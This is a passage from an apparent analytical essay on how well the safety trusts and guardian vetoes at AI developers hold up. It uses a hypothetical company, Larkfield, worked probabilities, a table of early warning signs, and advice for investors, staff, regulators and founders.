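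Larkfield lists in its fifth year, selling its third round of new shares to the public. The money makes it less dependent on its supplier, and analysts start asking about safety. But other shareholders now have 69.3% of the votes, closer to the 75% they need to end the trust's powers over the founders' objections. If the founders had set the threshold at two-thirds, 96% of those votes would be enough. A fourth round would leave the founders with 24.6%, too little to block removal on their own even under the 75% rule. Larkfield could raise the threshold to 85% before the listing, when new investors can still take it into account in the price they pay, but this would also make bad trustees harder to remove.

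The founders retire in the ninth year and sell their shares to the public. The supplier now has 12.8% of the votes and the fund has 16%. Together they can block any attempt to end the trust's powers, as the founders once could. The trust's survival may therefore depend on the two investors it is most likely to annoy, and removal is the most likely failure. The threshold may also be lower than it looks. If the rule required 75% of the votes cast and shareholders cast only 80% of their votes, 60% of all votes would be enough to end the trust's powers.

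Larkfield could give the trust a fourth board seat once the founders leave. If that raised the trust's chance of being empowered from 20% to 70%, protection would work about 18% of the time. But the trust's directors could then dismiss the chief executive on their own, which would make overreach more likely. Fixed, non-renewable terms would at least limit how long a bad trustee stays.

Power is Larkfield's weakest step at every stage, so the veto helps more than any of the later repairs. Until the first funding round, the founders could have adopted it without anyone else's consent. They could have limited the losses from a mistake by having each veto lapse after 90 days unless a panel of outside toxicologists confirmed it. A mistaken veto would then cost about $60 million in sales, plus the loan if its deadline were not extended.

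### Early warning signs

Most warning signs also have an innocent explanation, and the table gives a check that could help to tell the two apart.

| Warning sign | Failure it may point to | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guardian's seat stays empty for months | Capture | Qualified people without conflicts of interest are hard to find | Whether anyone rejected candidates, and what the board decided meanwhile |
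| Tests before launch get shorter | Drift | Software now does the same tests faster | What the tests covered and which flaws appeared after launch |
| Several senior safety researchers leave | Drift | A rival offered them more money | Whether the company replaced them, and whether they can speak freely |
| Managers label most releases as updates | Misfire | The changes really are small | Whether outside tests find new dangerous abilities |
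| Guardians never vote against managers | Capture | They settle disagreements before the vote | Whether plans changed after guardians saw them |
| A supplier ties funding to revenue | Drift | Lenders want proof that customers will pay | Whether a safety delay extends the deadline |
| The public report drops a measure | Drift | The measure is out of date | Whether the company still publishes the old figures somewhere |

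One sign alone is weak evidence that a company is failing. Suppose each of the seven signs has a 20% chance of appearing in a given year at a healthy company and a 50% chance at a failing one, and the signs appear independently. A healthy company would still have a 79% chance of showing at least one. It would have about a 15% chance of showing three or more, compared with 77% at a failing company. In practice the signs are not independent. One bad quarter could cause both departures and shorter tests, so three signs with a common cause are weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

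The table lists no sign of overreach, which can happen suddenly. An assessor worried about it should look for guardians who make public statements on subjects outside their mandate or stop explaining their decisions to managers, though either behavior may just mean that the guardians are independent.

### What different people would do with the answers

An investor will focus most on mistaken interventions by guardians, because she bears much of the cost. She should still want guardians to stop truly harmful products. Reuters reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists on such issues. An investor in Larkfield might accept the veto but insist on the 90-day limit.

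Job candidates can use the procedure before they accept an offer. A candidate who cares about safety can ask whether she could call a trustee without her manager's permission, and whether a delayed launch would cancel the next share sale. Her own choices also affect the result, because guardians can withstand retaliation more easily if some staff would support them. Planning to leave if a launch is delayed would add to the risk.

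Regulators should care most about rivals, since regulators are responsible for the whole industry. Even a company with a 46% chance of stopping a dangerous launch would let more than half of such launches through, so a good score is no reason to exempt it from safety rules. Regulators can also improve steps that a company finds hard to fix alone. For example, they could require every developer to publish its trust and voting agreements, or ban contracts that penalize a company for a safety delay.

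The questions are most useful to founders before they raise money. Founders will find it hard to imagine their own judgment as the problem, so they should assume that their successors will be less careful. A founder who wouldn't want a stranger to have her powers should limit those powers while she still holds them.

### Limits of the procedure

Hindsight can distort every step. Anyone assessing OpenAI today knows that its staff and Microsoft defeated the directors in 2023, so they will give the directors a low chance of withstanding retaliation. They might not have done so a month before the crisis. A fairer test would give assessors a company's documents from before a crisis, with the names removed, and ask for their estimates, though they may still recognize the company because there are so few. With new companies, assessors can write down their estimates and the evidence that would change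 them, then check both a few years later.

Unpublished agreements can make the answer on legal power almost useless. A public charter sometimes contains clues about them. For example, loops noticed that Anthropic's charter before the listing took its definition of "Founders" from a separate voting agreement, which implied that the unpublished agreement was already in force. An earlier version required approval from either 61% of directors or one particular investor director for certain matters, but another secret agreement listed those matters. An assessor who cannot read such terms should calculate the result with both a generous guess and a harsh one. In the first example, changing the chance of being empowered from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the result from 22% to about 6%.

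There are also too few cases to check whether the procedure works. Even the three companies that Fried and Reiter studied differ, because Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic chose to have guardians, while OpenAI has them because it began as a nonprofit. A long record at one company would not help much either, because guardians with a 17% chance of success in each conflict would still fail in all of their first ten conflicts about 16% of the time.

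Finally, the probabilities are guesses, and small errors in them add up. If each of the four chances in the first example could be 0.1 higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Two assessors whose results differ that much may still agree on the weakest step, and that agreement is more useful than either percentage. For example, both may conclude that the guardians are most likely to fail when a supplier threatens them, and that the company should therefore find a second supplier.
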